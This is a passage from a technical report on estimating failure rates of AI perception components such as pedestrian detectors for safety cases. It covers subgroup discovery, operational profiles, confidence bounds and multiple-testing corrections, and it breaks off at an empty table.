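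The number of samples in a leaf limits how low a failure rate they can support. For a traffic sign classifier, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) required at least 200 samples per leaf and 99.9% confidence. Even if the classifier makes no errors, 200 samples cannot support a failure rate below 3.4% at that confidence. Supporting a rate of 0.1% would take about 6,900 error-free samples. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), which classifies blood cells, accepted leaves of 50 samples for some cell types at 99% confidence, where the lowest rate that can be supported is 8.8%.

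A tree can also overlook situations that a safety case needs to cover. The standard splitting rule favours splits that reduce the average uncertainty over all inputs. The invented detector does worse in fog than in rain at night, but separating rain at night brings seven times the gain of separating fog, because fog supplies only a thousandth of the demands. If each leaf must contain at least 200 samples, the 100 fog demands could not form their own leaf and would be merged into a larger one. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) noted that inputs with a particular quality problem may be sparse in a representative sample. Engineers can avoid this problem by splitting off known hazards by hand before they run the algorithm.

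### Weak groups that nobody listed

A tree can split only on factors that somebody recorded, so it can miss others that affect the failure rate. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to unrecognized subsets of cases on which a model does much worse than its average, and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. For example, a classifier for collapsed lungs can score well by recognizing the chest drains of patients already under treatment, while missing the untreated patients who need the diagnosis most. The paper looked for such subsets by adding finer labels, having people examine the errors for patterns, and clustering the images with an algorithm.

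According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically important failures still don't always match the patient and scanner data that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that clustering usually works on the network's internal representation of an image, and training encourages the network to discard irrelevant variation from that representation. If a failure comes from a subtle change in how the scanner records images, the representation may no longer contain that change, so clustering may miss the failure.

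Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared several discovery methods on four datasets, each with two weak groups known in advance. In Waterbirds, for example, the weak groups are land birds photographed over water and water birds photographed over land. The CB-SLICE method needs a network that first predicts concepts a person can understand, such as the bird's size, and derives its answer from them. The method then clusters the misclassified images by their predicted concepts. Domino, an older method, clusters images in the representation space of a separate image-and-text model, and Spotlight searches for regions where errors are concentrated.

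The table gives results for concept-based networks whose two stages were trained together. For each known weak group, the researchers took the best-matching cluster. The first figure is the share of the cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the weak group, and the second is the share of all the cluster's images that do.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83% / 76% | 62% / 24% | 0% / 4% |
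| CelebA (faces) | 84% / 66% | 64% / 53% | 10% / 9% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 91% / 86% | 86% / 40% | 13% / 11% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 100% / 95% | 41% / 2% | 5% / 1% |

CB-SLICE clearly improves on the older methods, but a person who looks only at the typical images would still overrate those methods. More than half of Domino's typical Waterbirds images belong to the right group, compared with only a quarter of the full cluster. A benchmark with two planted weaknesses also cannot show how many unplanted ones a method would miss.

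CB-SLICE groups only misclassified images, so the failure rate inside each cluster is 100%. To estimate a situation's failure rate, engineers have to turn the cluster into a rule that defines the situation, such as "land bird over water", and also count the correctly classified images that fit the rule. Konforti and colleagues did this for land birds over water and found that the network classified about 80% of the images correctly.

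*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of conditions from the operational design domain, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and how much of the body is hidden. A general image-and-text model labels every test image with these conditions, and a search algorithm looks for combinations with unusually high error rates. Developers can easily read the result and see what data to collect. The labels are the weak point, because the labelling model worked well on portraits but noticeably worse on real street scenes with poor light and half-hidden people. The method also cannot find a weakness in a condition that isn't on the list. It still seems a better starting point for a safety case than unnamed clusters, because engineers can more easily count how often a situation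 such as "mostly hidden pedestrian at night" occurs in operation.

### Choosing cells after seeing the failures

All these searches can turn up apparent weaknesses that are due to chance. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of demands everywhere, and engineers sort 10,000 test demands into 100 cells of 100. There is an 84% chance that at least one cell will show a failure rate of 4% or more. If the engineers report that cell as a weakness, the team will try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

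The opposite mistake is more dangerous. In the same test, about 37 cells will contain no failures by chance. If the engineers restrict the operational design domain to those cells, they can use the 3,700 demands without a failure to calculate an upper bound of 0.08% on the failure rate. The true rate there is still 1%, twelve times as high. Hamlet and Taylor compare this reasoning to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow.

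Engineers can avoid this error by choosing the cells on one set of demands and counting failures on another. Once the cells are fixed, the second set is an ordinary sample from each of them, and the usual bound is valid however the engineers chose them. In the example, 3,700 fresh demands from the 37 chosen cells would contain about 37 failures, and the error would be obvious. The two sets should come from different drives, or near-identical video frames will end up in both. If the engineers redraw the cells after looking at the second set, they need a third set to count failures on.

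Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested this safeguard on a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked it 160 questions about linked tables, split into a discovery half and a held-out half. On the discovery half, the error rate was 67 percentage points higher for questions that needed a long chain of lookups than for the rest. On the held-out half, the gap was 48 points, so the pattern was real but smaller than it first appeared.

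They also shuffled the errors at random, so any pattern found was false. In the setting with the most candidate patterns (41), their method selected at least one false pattern in 23% of trials, and the held-out check cut this to 8.5%. A standard correction for testing many patterns did better, selecting at least one false pattern in 4.6% of trials before the check and 1.4% after it.

This safeguard leaves less data for each step. With only 55 to 80 questions in each half, Repantis and colleagues calculated that their method would confirm a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. If a search of a small test set finds no weak situations, that is therefore only weak evidence that the component has none. It is sensible to start from the experts' list, search one part of the data for conditions missing from that list, write down the final set of cells, and only then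 count failures in the rest of the data.

### Tiny regions of the input space

Dong and colleagues take a very different approach, dividing the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. In their main example, a model classifies points in a unit square, each a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The method has four steps.

1. **Partition.** Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, here 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller. A width of 0.004 gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
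2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** Place a smooth bump *K* of width *h* on each of the *n* data points *X*ⱼ. The estimated density at a point *x* is 1/(*nh*) times the sum of *K*((*x* − *X*ⱼ)/*h*). The density at the centre of cell *i*, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its share of operation, Opᵢ.
3. **Estimate the failure rate in each cell.** Draw random points in the cell and take the share that the classifier gets wrong, λᵢ. The correct label comes from the data points in the cell. If the cell is empty, the classifier's own majority answer serves as the label. If the data points in a cell disagree, λᵢ is set to 1.
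4. **Combine.** The overall failure rate λ is the sum of Opᵢ × λᵢ. With E for an estimate's mean and V for its variance,

E[λ] = sum of E[λᵢ] × E[Opᵢ]

V[λ] = sum of (E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ])

upper bound = E[λ] + *z* √V[λ], where *z* = 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

The published results for three sets of points appear to contain an error. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for the published mean and variance.

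| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Mean E[λ] | Variance V[λ] | Published bound | Recalculated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Synthetic 1 | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 |
| Synthetic 2 | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 |

For the main example, 1.96 times the square root of 0.000004 is 0.0039, so the bound should be about 0.0088. Adding 1.96 times the variance itself gives the published 0.004899, and the other rows show the same pattern. Alternatively, the variance column may contain standard deviations, in which case the published bounds are right. An earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), contains the same numbers.

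A more serious concern is that the test errors exceed the bounds. In the main example, the classifier got 1.8% of test points wrong, which is twice the bound even after recalculation. In the first synthetic dataset, the test error is five times the bound. Dong and colleagues take a low average cell failure rate as a sign that the classifier is robust, but the rate is probably also low because of how the method treats empty cells. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its majority answer becomes the "correct" label and the cell counts as free of failures.

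The method rests on seven assumptions, which the paper sets out with unusual candour:

1. Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance.
2. The dataset has the same distribution as real use.
3. All inputs in a small enough cell share one correct label.
4. The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
5. Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
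6. The estimates of all the λᵢ and Opᵢ are independent of one another.
7. For images, the choice of which cells to sample is the main source of uncertainty.

The sixth cannot be strictly true, because the shares must add up to 1. In the main example the bumps in step 2 are also 50 cells wide, so neighbouring cells have similar errors in their shares. Since the classifier's mistakes cluster along the boundary between the two labels, the calculated variance is probably too low.

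Photographs have far too many dimensions for a full grid. Dong and colleagues apply the method to underwater images of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours. Splitting each pixel's three colour values into just two ranges each would give a number of cells about 59,000 digits long. They therefore compress the images to eight dimensions, estimate how common each kind of image is in that compressed form, and test only a random sample of small regions around real images. The earlier version tested the most common regions. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it tested 23,000 regions at 6.74 seconds each, or about 43 hours in total, and estimated a failure rate of 23%, against an ordinary test error of 8.5%. The gap suggests that small disturbances to the images cause many errors that the test set doesn't contain, but nobody can tell a driver or a regulator which of the 23,000 regions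 to avoid.

### Why no guarantee can hold at every point

Theorems about prediction sets show why cells cannot shrink indefinitely without assumptions like these. The National Academies give the example of a classifier that returns several possible labels for a photograph of a fox squirrel, with a 99% guarantee that the true label is among them. This guarantee holds on average over all photographs, but ideally it would hold for each kind of photograph, however finely described.

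Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that a method cannot usefully guarantee coverage at every input when inputs vary continuously and the method assumes nothing about their distribution. To meet such a guarantee, it would have to return nearly every label, or an interval of infinite length, almost all the time.

The same reasoning applies to failure rates. Suppose the detector always fails on images within a tiny distance of one particular camera image. If that region is small enough, a test of any practical size will almost certainly contain no images from it, so the results will look the same as those of a detector that works there. A method that gives valid 95% upper bounds in every possible world must therefore give a bound of 100% for that image at least about 95% of the time, even when the detector is excellent.

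Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021) showed that it doesn't help much to compromise by requiring the guarantee only for groups that make up at least 1% of demands, if it must hold for every such group. One of these groups might consist of all the failures plus enough successes to reach 1% of demands. To keep the failure rate in that group below 1%, the overall failure rate has to be below 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Guaranteeing a 1% limit for every such group is therefore no easier than guaranteeing an overall limit that is a hundred times as strict.

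A finite list of groups, fixed in advance, avoids the problem. Each group occurs with some definite frequency, so with enough testing its demands accumulate, and the ordinary bound applies to them without any assumption about what the images look like. However, the result is still an average within the group. A 2% failure rate for rain at night is little evidence of how the system will handle a pedestrian in dark clothing standing beside a headlamp's reflection in a puddle. If engineers are worried about that case, they have to add it to the list and collect the data.

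## Measuring how often each situation occurs

Once engineers have fixed the list of situations, they need the share of demands that falls in each one. An error in a share causes an error in the estimated overall failure rate. If fog is twice as common as the engineers assumed, it will cause twice as many failures as they allowed for.

### Musa's operational profile

John Musa and colleagues developed the operational profile in the 1980s. Musa defines it in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article for the website StickyMinds, as the complete set of a system's operations with their probabilities. According to his *The Operational Profile* (1996), it is meant to make tests realistic, so that the measured reliability reflects real use. The StickyMinds article uses the example of a lightly disguised AT&T service that forwards calls and faxes. Processing a fax accounted for 17% of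 operations, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases.

Musa found that developers worried too much about where to get the probabilities. They can often get them from an earlier release or a similar product, and the business case for a new product must already contain a forecast of use. If all else fails, he recommends making a reasonable estimate, because he considers a profile with errors far better than none. This is sound advice for allocating test effort, but a safety case needs more accuracy. Moving 1.3% of demands from clear days into fog was enough to push the invented detector over its target.

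### Logs, public records and estimates

A pedestrian detector does not record the people it misses, so its log underestimates the share of pedestrians who appear in conditions where it performs worse. Suppose that 5% of pedestrians appear in fog, and that the detector finds 25% of them and 65% of everyone else. Fog then accounts for only 2% of the pedestrians in the log. To estimate the true share, people have to label a random sample of the recordings.

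Labelling errors distort frequency estimates most for rare situations. If 0.1% of miles are foggy and the weather-labelling software records 1% of clear miles as foggy, the logged share of foggy miles will be about eleven times the true share.

Weather services publish how often it rains or is foggy, but their figures count hours at a weather station, not hours of driving. People may stay at home in a storm, and fog is more common during the morning commute than over the whole year. Engineers can correct for this by matching the time and place of each trip to the weather record, or by weighting each hour by its traffic count.

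Public crash records are little help in measuring how often each situation occurs. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses the US regulator's file of automated-vehicle crashes, which contains no mileage, so it takes its mileage from Waymo's own announcements. These gave a total of 170.7 million driverless miles in four metropolitan areas up to December 2025, not broken down by weather or light. For *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) searched accident databases in the United States, Britain and Germany and found none with enough detail.

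In a region where the fleet has never driven, engineers have to estimate how often each situation will occur. Popov suggests using data on human-driven cars there and combining each situation's expected share of driving with the failure rate already measured for it elsewhere. This works only for conditions the fleet has met, so a fleet that has driven only in a mild climate would have no measured failure rate for a polar winter.

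Logs have further gaps when people use the software in many different ways. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that logs may contain few examples of important kinds of task, that privacy limits how closely a profile can fit one user, and that recorded feedback may be selective.

### Demands, miles or hours

The same fleet has a different profile for each unit of exposure. Take an invented fleet that drives for 100 hours:

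| Situation | Hours | Miles | Pedestrians | Share of hours | Share of miles | Share of pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City by day | 50 | 750 | 6,000 | 50% | 22.4% | 93.4% |
| City by night | 10 | 200 | 400 | 10% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Motorway | 40 | 2,400 | 24 | 40% | 71.6% | 0.4% |

Each situation's share must be measured in the same unit as its failure rate. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in the city by day, 1% in the city by night and 5% on the motorway. Weighting these rates by pedestrians gives the correct overall rate, 0.17%. Weighting them by miles gives 3.7%, which is 21 times too high, because the motorway accounts for most of the miles but almost none of the pedestrians.

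Musa preferred what he called natural units, such as telephone calls or transactions, because customers care about them directly. For a pedestrian detector the natural unit is the demand, meaning each pedestrian it has to detect. Its failure rate per demand stays the same when the streets get busier, while its failure rate per mile rises. Miles are much easier to count, but engineers can convert them to demands by multiplying the miles driven in each situation by the average number of pedestrians per mile there, which they can estimate from a modest sample of labelled recordings.

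### Uncertainty about the shares

The usual way to express uncertainty about a profile is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two classes. It has one positive parameter for each situation. If the parameters are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and add up to *A*, the expected share of situation *i* is *a*ᵢ/*A*. To update the distribution, the assessor adds the number of new demands in each situation to its parameter. For clear weather, rain and fog:

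Before: Dirichlet(80, 15, 5), with expected shares of 80%, 15% and 5%

After 700, 260 and 40 new demands: Dirichlet(780, 275, 45), with expected shares of 70.9%, 25.0% and 4.1%

The first line carries as much weight as 100 observed demands. The standard deviation of the fog share falls from 2.2 percentage points to 0.6, provided the demands are independent. If all 40 foggy demands came from one morning, the assessor has seen fog on only one occasion and should be far less certain.

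With a short log, the result depends heavily on the starting parameters. According to *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language-model agents, a single Dirichlet prior is rarely defensible in that case. The paper uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which fixes only the prior's total weight *s* and allows any division of that weight among the situations. If *m* of *M* logged demands fall in a situation, its expected share lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*). With *s* = 2 and 2 foggy demands out of 50, the range is 3.8% to 7.7%. With 200 out of 5,000, it shrinks to between 4.00% and 4.04%. These ranges do not include sampling error.

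A less obvious limitation of the Dirichlet is that a rise in one share always makes the others likely to be lower. Real shares can rise together, as those of rain at night and fog at night may in a bad winter. The Dirichlet also leaves out how long each condition lasts and what follows it. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) describes an alternative that treats operating conditions as states a car moves between. One such model has eight states, each combining junction or open road, fast or slow, and braking or not. Popov and his collaborators estimated the transition rates from a proprietary record of human driving. In this model, the perception system can overlook a hazard only when the car enters a braking state, so the number of entries matters as well as the time spent there.

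### Building a profile from separate frequencies

Weather offices and railway operators usually know how common each condition is on its own, but seldom how common each combination is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a six-step method for computing how common the combinations are. The method produces a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), a structured description of the domain with a probability attached to every class of situation.

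1. **Describe the domain.** Engineers draw a tree of the things that can occur, their properties and the possible values, such as weather, rainfall and snow. They keep dividing until the failure rate is probably equal throughout each class, although Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly achievable in practice.
2. **Give each property its own frequencies.** Each season gets 25%, and a standard formula for wind speeds gives the share of strong winds. At this stage the engineers ignore all links between properties.
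3. **Describe the links as rules or functions.** A rule may exclude snow in warm weather. A function may make temperature rise until midday and then fall. A noise setting controls how closely the values follow the function.
4. **Compute the joint distribution.** An algorithm looks for a table of combinations that keeps all the frequencies from step 2 and follows the links as closely as it can.
5. **Draw test cases.** A program samples combinations in proportion to their probability and then picks concrete values, such as 87 km/h for a "fast" train. To test one situation alone, engineers hold it fixed and sample everything else.
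6. **Reweight existing results.** Engineers assign old test cases to the classes and weight each class by its modelled frequency.

As an example of step 4, suppose that 30% of days are cold, 70% are warm and 5% have snow. If temperature and snow were independent, 3.5% of days would be both warm and snowy. The rule sets that figure to zero, so all the snow must fall on cold days. The table then has 5% cold days with snow, 25% cold days without snow and 70% warm days without snow.

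With more classes, many tables fit the same totals. The algorithm chooses the one whose values lie closest on average to the given function, which is an optimal transport problem. To add noise, it gives combinations *d* classes away from the function a weight of exp(−β*d*²) and rescales the rows and columns until they match the totals again. A large β keeps the variables close to the function, and a β near zero makes them almost independent.

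Wiesbrock illustrates reweighting with a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester can obtain this figure by reweighting. The first would count each dog picture about 4.3 times and each cat picture about 0.63 times. The first tester's reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures in the right mix, because 100 dog pictures now carry nearly half the weight. Reweighting also cannot help with a class that has no test cases.

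The example has its own denominator problem, because the ratio of three to four counts animals, while each demand on the classifier is a picture. A camera on a pavement would probably capture far more dogs than cats, since dogs go for walks and many cats stay indoors.

### The automatic train case

Wiesbrock's larger example models what an automatic train may encounter. Each track has three to seven sections, and each section has a length, a curvature and a direction. Urban lines make up 10% of tracks and freight lines 40%. The shape of the sections depends on the type of line, so high-speed lines have longer, straighter ones. The model also includes weather, signals, stations, woods and roads that cross the track. A program generates complete scenes from the model, including one with a train, two cars, several signals, a station and a wood.

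The example shows that one person can write down and sample from a model with many linked parts. But many of its frequencies are placeholders. The number of track sections and the positions of signals follow uniform distributions, and the model leaves out that drivers slow down before a crossing. Engineers in the AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary version to generate test cases, which they rendered in simulators as prototypes for testing an object detector. Wiesbrock's next step is to try the method thoroughly on a real AI component and compare it with conventional methods. He cites earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models did better than test sets that simply cover combinations. A safety case would still need someone to check the computed frequencies of combinations against counts from a real line.

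### Linked conditions, chosen drives and drift

Engineers without such a model often multiply frequencies as though the conditions were independent. If 30% of a detector's demands come in darkness and 10% in rain, multiplying gives 3% for rain at night. But suppose the demands are split equally between a winter half of the year, with 50% in darkness and 15% in rain, and a summer half, with 10% in darkness and 5% in rain. Even if rain and darkness are independent within each half, rain at night accounts for 4% of the year's demands.

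| Situation | Failure rate | Share if independent | Share with seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.05% | 63% | 64% |
| Rainy day | 0.1% | 7% | 6% |
| Dry night | 0.3% | 27% | 26% |
| Rainy night | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.18% | 0.20% |

Wiesbrock adds season and time of day to his weather model for the same reason. The two totals of 30% and 10% alone allow any share of rainy nights from zero to 10%, and any overall failure rate from 0.13% to 0.30%. Where a computed joint distribution falls in that range depends on the links and noise the modeller chose. When a combination has a high failure rate, engineers should count directly how often it occurs.

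Test drives cause a different error because engineers choose where the cars go. A team looking for faults will record too much rain and darkness, while a team that cancels drives in bad weather will record too little rain. Musa's testers also ran critical operations more often than customers did. This uneven sampling is fine as long as engineers take the operational profile from trips that customers chose and use test drives only to estimate failure rates.

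Profiles also change over time, and a Dirichlet estimate that keeps adding counts reacts slowly. If a fleet logs a million miles, 5% of them in rain at night, and then moves to a city where the share is 20%, the updated estimate is still only 6.4% after another 100,000 miles. Comparing the latest month with the whole record would reveal the change immediately.

### A fleet's profile and one car's profile

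In the DyAVSA paper, Popov uses his five invented cars again to show how a single car could estimate its own risk. Each car drives 100 miles without an accident. All five start with the same profile, a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10, so the most dangerous of the five conditions has an expected share of 10%. The table shows how the 100 miles change that share, and the expected accident rates that follow from his starting assumptions.

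| Profile | Miles in worst condition | Updated share | Accident rate per mile, car's own data | Accident rate per mile, fleet data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 7 of 100 | 8.5% | 0.21% | 0.19% |
| Car 3 | 45 of 100 | 27.5% | 0.30% | 0.26% |
| Whole fleet | 127 of 500 | 22.8% | – | 0.25% |

Popov proposes estimating each car's profile from its own miles, since only those show where it drives, and the accident rate in each condition from the whole fleet's miles and accidents, since all the cars run the same software. The last column shows that car 1 is safer than the fleet average and car 3 is slightly less safe, which the manufacturer could not see from the fleet figure alone.

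The starting profile hides part of the difference. It counts as 100 imagined miles, as many as each car actually drove, so car 3 gets a 27.5% share for a condition in which it spent 45% of its driving time. Using its actual shares would raise its expected accident rate from 0.26% to 0.32%. But 100 miles may cover only a single unusual week, and it would take a longer log to show whether those shares are typical for the car.

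Popov suggests that a manufacturer could use such estimates to warn only the owners whose driving conditions break the safety claim, instead of recalling every car. He calculates that existing mobile networks could carry the data for millions of cars. The harder requirement is for each car to recognize its operating condition reliably. A car that logs foggy miles as clear ones will underestimate its own risk and distort the failure rates it shares with the rest of the fleet.

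## Estimating the failure rate within each situation

Once engineers have measured the shares, they still need the failure rate within each situation. They must define which failures matter for safety, determine the correct answer for each demand, assign each demand to a situation, count the failures and compute a bound. The invented pedestrian detector missed 5 of 100 pedestrians in fog, and an error at any of these steps can affect how reliable that figure is.

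### From recordings to a count

A detector gives every candidate pedestrian a score and reports those above a threshold, so a failure rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, degraded photographs in 17 ways. The threshold with the best balance of misses and false alarms fell from about 0.27 on clean images to about 0.05 on pixelated ones. If engineers adjust the threshold for bad weather, they have to count the failures again.

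Missing a pedestrian in a single frame seldom matters, because the camera takes another frame a fraction of a second later. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames in which the car detected the vehicle. Engineers might therefore define a failure as missing a pedestrian within braking distance in five consecutive frames.

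The rate of such failures can't be calculated from the rate per frame alone. If a detector misses 10% of frames independently, it misses all five frames in a given run once in 100,000 times. If the cause of the first miss persists, the detector may miss all five nearly one time in ten. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, gives an example of each. It treats position errors caused by rain or snow as independent, but errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface recur for as long as that car is in view.

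Engineers can count a missed pedestrian only if they know the pedestrian was there, and fog also makes pedestrians harder to see for the people who label the recordings. Suppose the labelers overlooked 10 pedestrians in the fog recordings, and the detector missed 8 of them. The count then rises from 5 misses in 100 demands to 13 in 110, or 11.8%, which is above the 95% bound of 10.2% calculated from the recorded count. A second sensor, or later frames in which the pedestrian is closer, can reveal some of the people the labelers overlooked.

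The situation label needs similar care. For *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026), three people labelled each of 503,875 images, and the majority vote set the label. When all three disagreed, the project marked the attribute as unknown or excluded it. A safety case should keep the unknowns as a separate cell, because excluding them removes the borderline weather.

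Automatic labelling is cheaper but can be much less accurate. *BDD100K* (2018), which introduced a large public collection of driving videos, reported average accuracies of only about 50 to 60% for a network that tagged weather and scenes. Newer models should do better, but even a very small labelling error rate can distort the estimate for a rare situation. If 1% of the invented detector's 80,000 clear-day demands are mislabelled "fog", the fog cell has 900 demands and about 5.4 failures, so its failure rate appears to be 0.6% instead of 5%.

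### A bound for the fog cell

The exact 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate in fog is 10.2%. At that rate, five or fewer misses in 100 would happen only 5% of the time. A Bayesian calculation with a Beta(1, 1) prior gives 10.1%.

The textbook shortcut adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate and gives an upper bound of 8.6%, which is too low. With no failures, it gives a bound of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and many rare situations have fewer than that.

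Engineers should also plan for some failures when they decide how many demands to collect. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) chooses the sample size so that a good enough perception system has at least an 80% chance of passing. If the target failure rate is 0.1% and the detector's true rate is half that, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a miss, so a test that allows no misses would usually reject it. Giving it an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence takes about 19,400 demands, with up to 12 misses allowed.

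### Twenty-five bounds at once

Each 95% bound can be too low up to 5% of the time. If engineers compute 25 bounds from separate demands, and each holds exactly 95% of the time, the chance that they all hold is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. On average, 1.25 of the bounds are too low, and the engineers can't tell which.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the bounds. With 25 bounds, each gets 5%/25 = 0.2%, so each is computed at 99.8% confidence. The chance that at least one bound is too low can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so all 25 hold at least 95% of the time, whether or not the errors in different cells are related. The table shows the correction's effect on the invented detector if its four situations belonged to a list of 25.

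| Situation | Misses / demands | Observed rate | 95% bound, alone | Bound as one of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 40 / 80,000 | 0.05% | 0.065% | 0.077% |
| Clear night | 45 / 15,000 | 0.3% | 0.38% | 0.45% |
| Rain at night | 98 / 4,900 | 2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Fog | 5 / 100 | 5% | 10.2% | 14.7% |

The correction has the largest effect where failures are few. In a cell with no failures, supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes 6,212 demands instead of 2,995. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) accounts for this increase in its estimates of how many frames a test needs. With *n* separate tests and a permitted error of α, the total data needed grows by a factor of *n*(1 + ln *n* / ln(1/α)). For two tests at 95% confidence, the factor is 2.46, and for 25 cells it would be about 52.

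Ordinary 95% bounds are enough if engineers will release the car only when all 25 bounds are below their targets. If one situation is really too dangerous, its bound will fall below the target at most 5% of the time, and the other 24 tests can only make a wrongful release less likely. Engineers need the correction if they instead let the car drive in whichever situations pass. If all 25 true rates were just above their targets, there would be a 72% chance that at least one situation passed by luck.

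*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a correction for much longer lists of groups, including overlapping ones. The method repeatedly resamples the test data with replacement, records the largest error across all groups after scaling for group size, and sets bounds that allow for that error. In one demonstration, 4,000 data points gave simultaneous bounds for 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input. The guarantee holds only in large samples, and the bounds loosen quickly for groups below a chosen size, which was 1% of the data in the demonstration. The fog cell has only 0.1% of the data, so the exact bound with a Bonferroni correction is safer there.

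Cherian and Candès use a weaker standard for flagging groups that may have a problem, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. They examined 58 groups in data on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. Engineers could use the same standard to decide where to collect more driving data.

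### Pedestrians in the same picture

The bounds so far count every pedestrian as a separate trial. But if fog is thick enough to hide one person in an image, it probably hides the person next to them too. Successive video frames are even more alike. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, measures how much information such groups lose:

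effective number of demands = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of demands in each group and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes from the same group. Suppose the 100 pedestrians in fog appear in 25 images, four to an image, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 100 demands carry as much information as 40 independent ones. Scaling the failures by the same factor gives 2 in 40, and the 95% bound rises from 10.2% to 14.9%. The effective number of demands would range from 100 if ρ were 0 to 25, the number of images, if ρ were 1.

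The formula assumes groups of roughly equal size and requires an estimate of ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation in the data without a separate estimate of ρ but need many groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8 to 12% of the time. In simulations of grouped test questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave intervals of the right width at every sample size tested.

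Engineers also have to choose the right group. Becker and colleagues noticed that up to 48 labelled images in BDD100K share the first part of their file names, and treated each such set as one unit, even though every image comes from a different video. Their daytime city test set has 8,817 people but only 2,248 units. For fog, the natural unit is the spell of fog. If all 100 demands came from one foggy morning, no formula could correct the bound, because the data contain no information about how foggy mornings differ.

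### When nobody can vouch for independence

An assessor may suspect dependence without being able to measure it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate the least confidence such an assessor can justify. They use a model in which each test may depend on the one before. Write *x* for the failure rate and λ for the chance that a failure follows a failure. For the overall rate to stay at *x*, the chance that a failure follows a success must be (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*). The probability of *n* tests without a failure is then

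(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ = *x*, the tests are independent and the probability is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If λ = 1, the outcome never changes, so the probability is 1 − *x* however many tests are run.

Before testing, the assessor states a few beliefs, such as the chance that the tests are positively correlated. The method then picks, from all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. The table uses Salako and Zhao's formula for an assessor who is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. In the last column, the assessor believes there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated.

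| Tests without a failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
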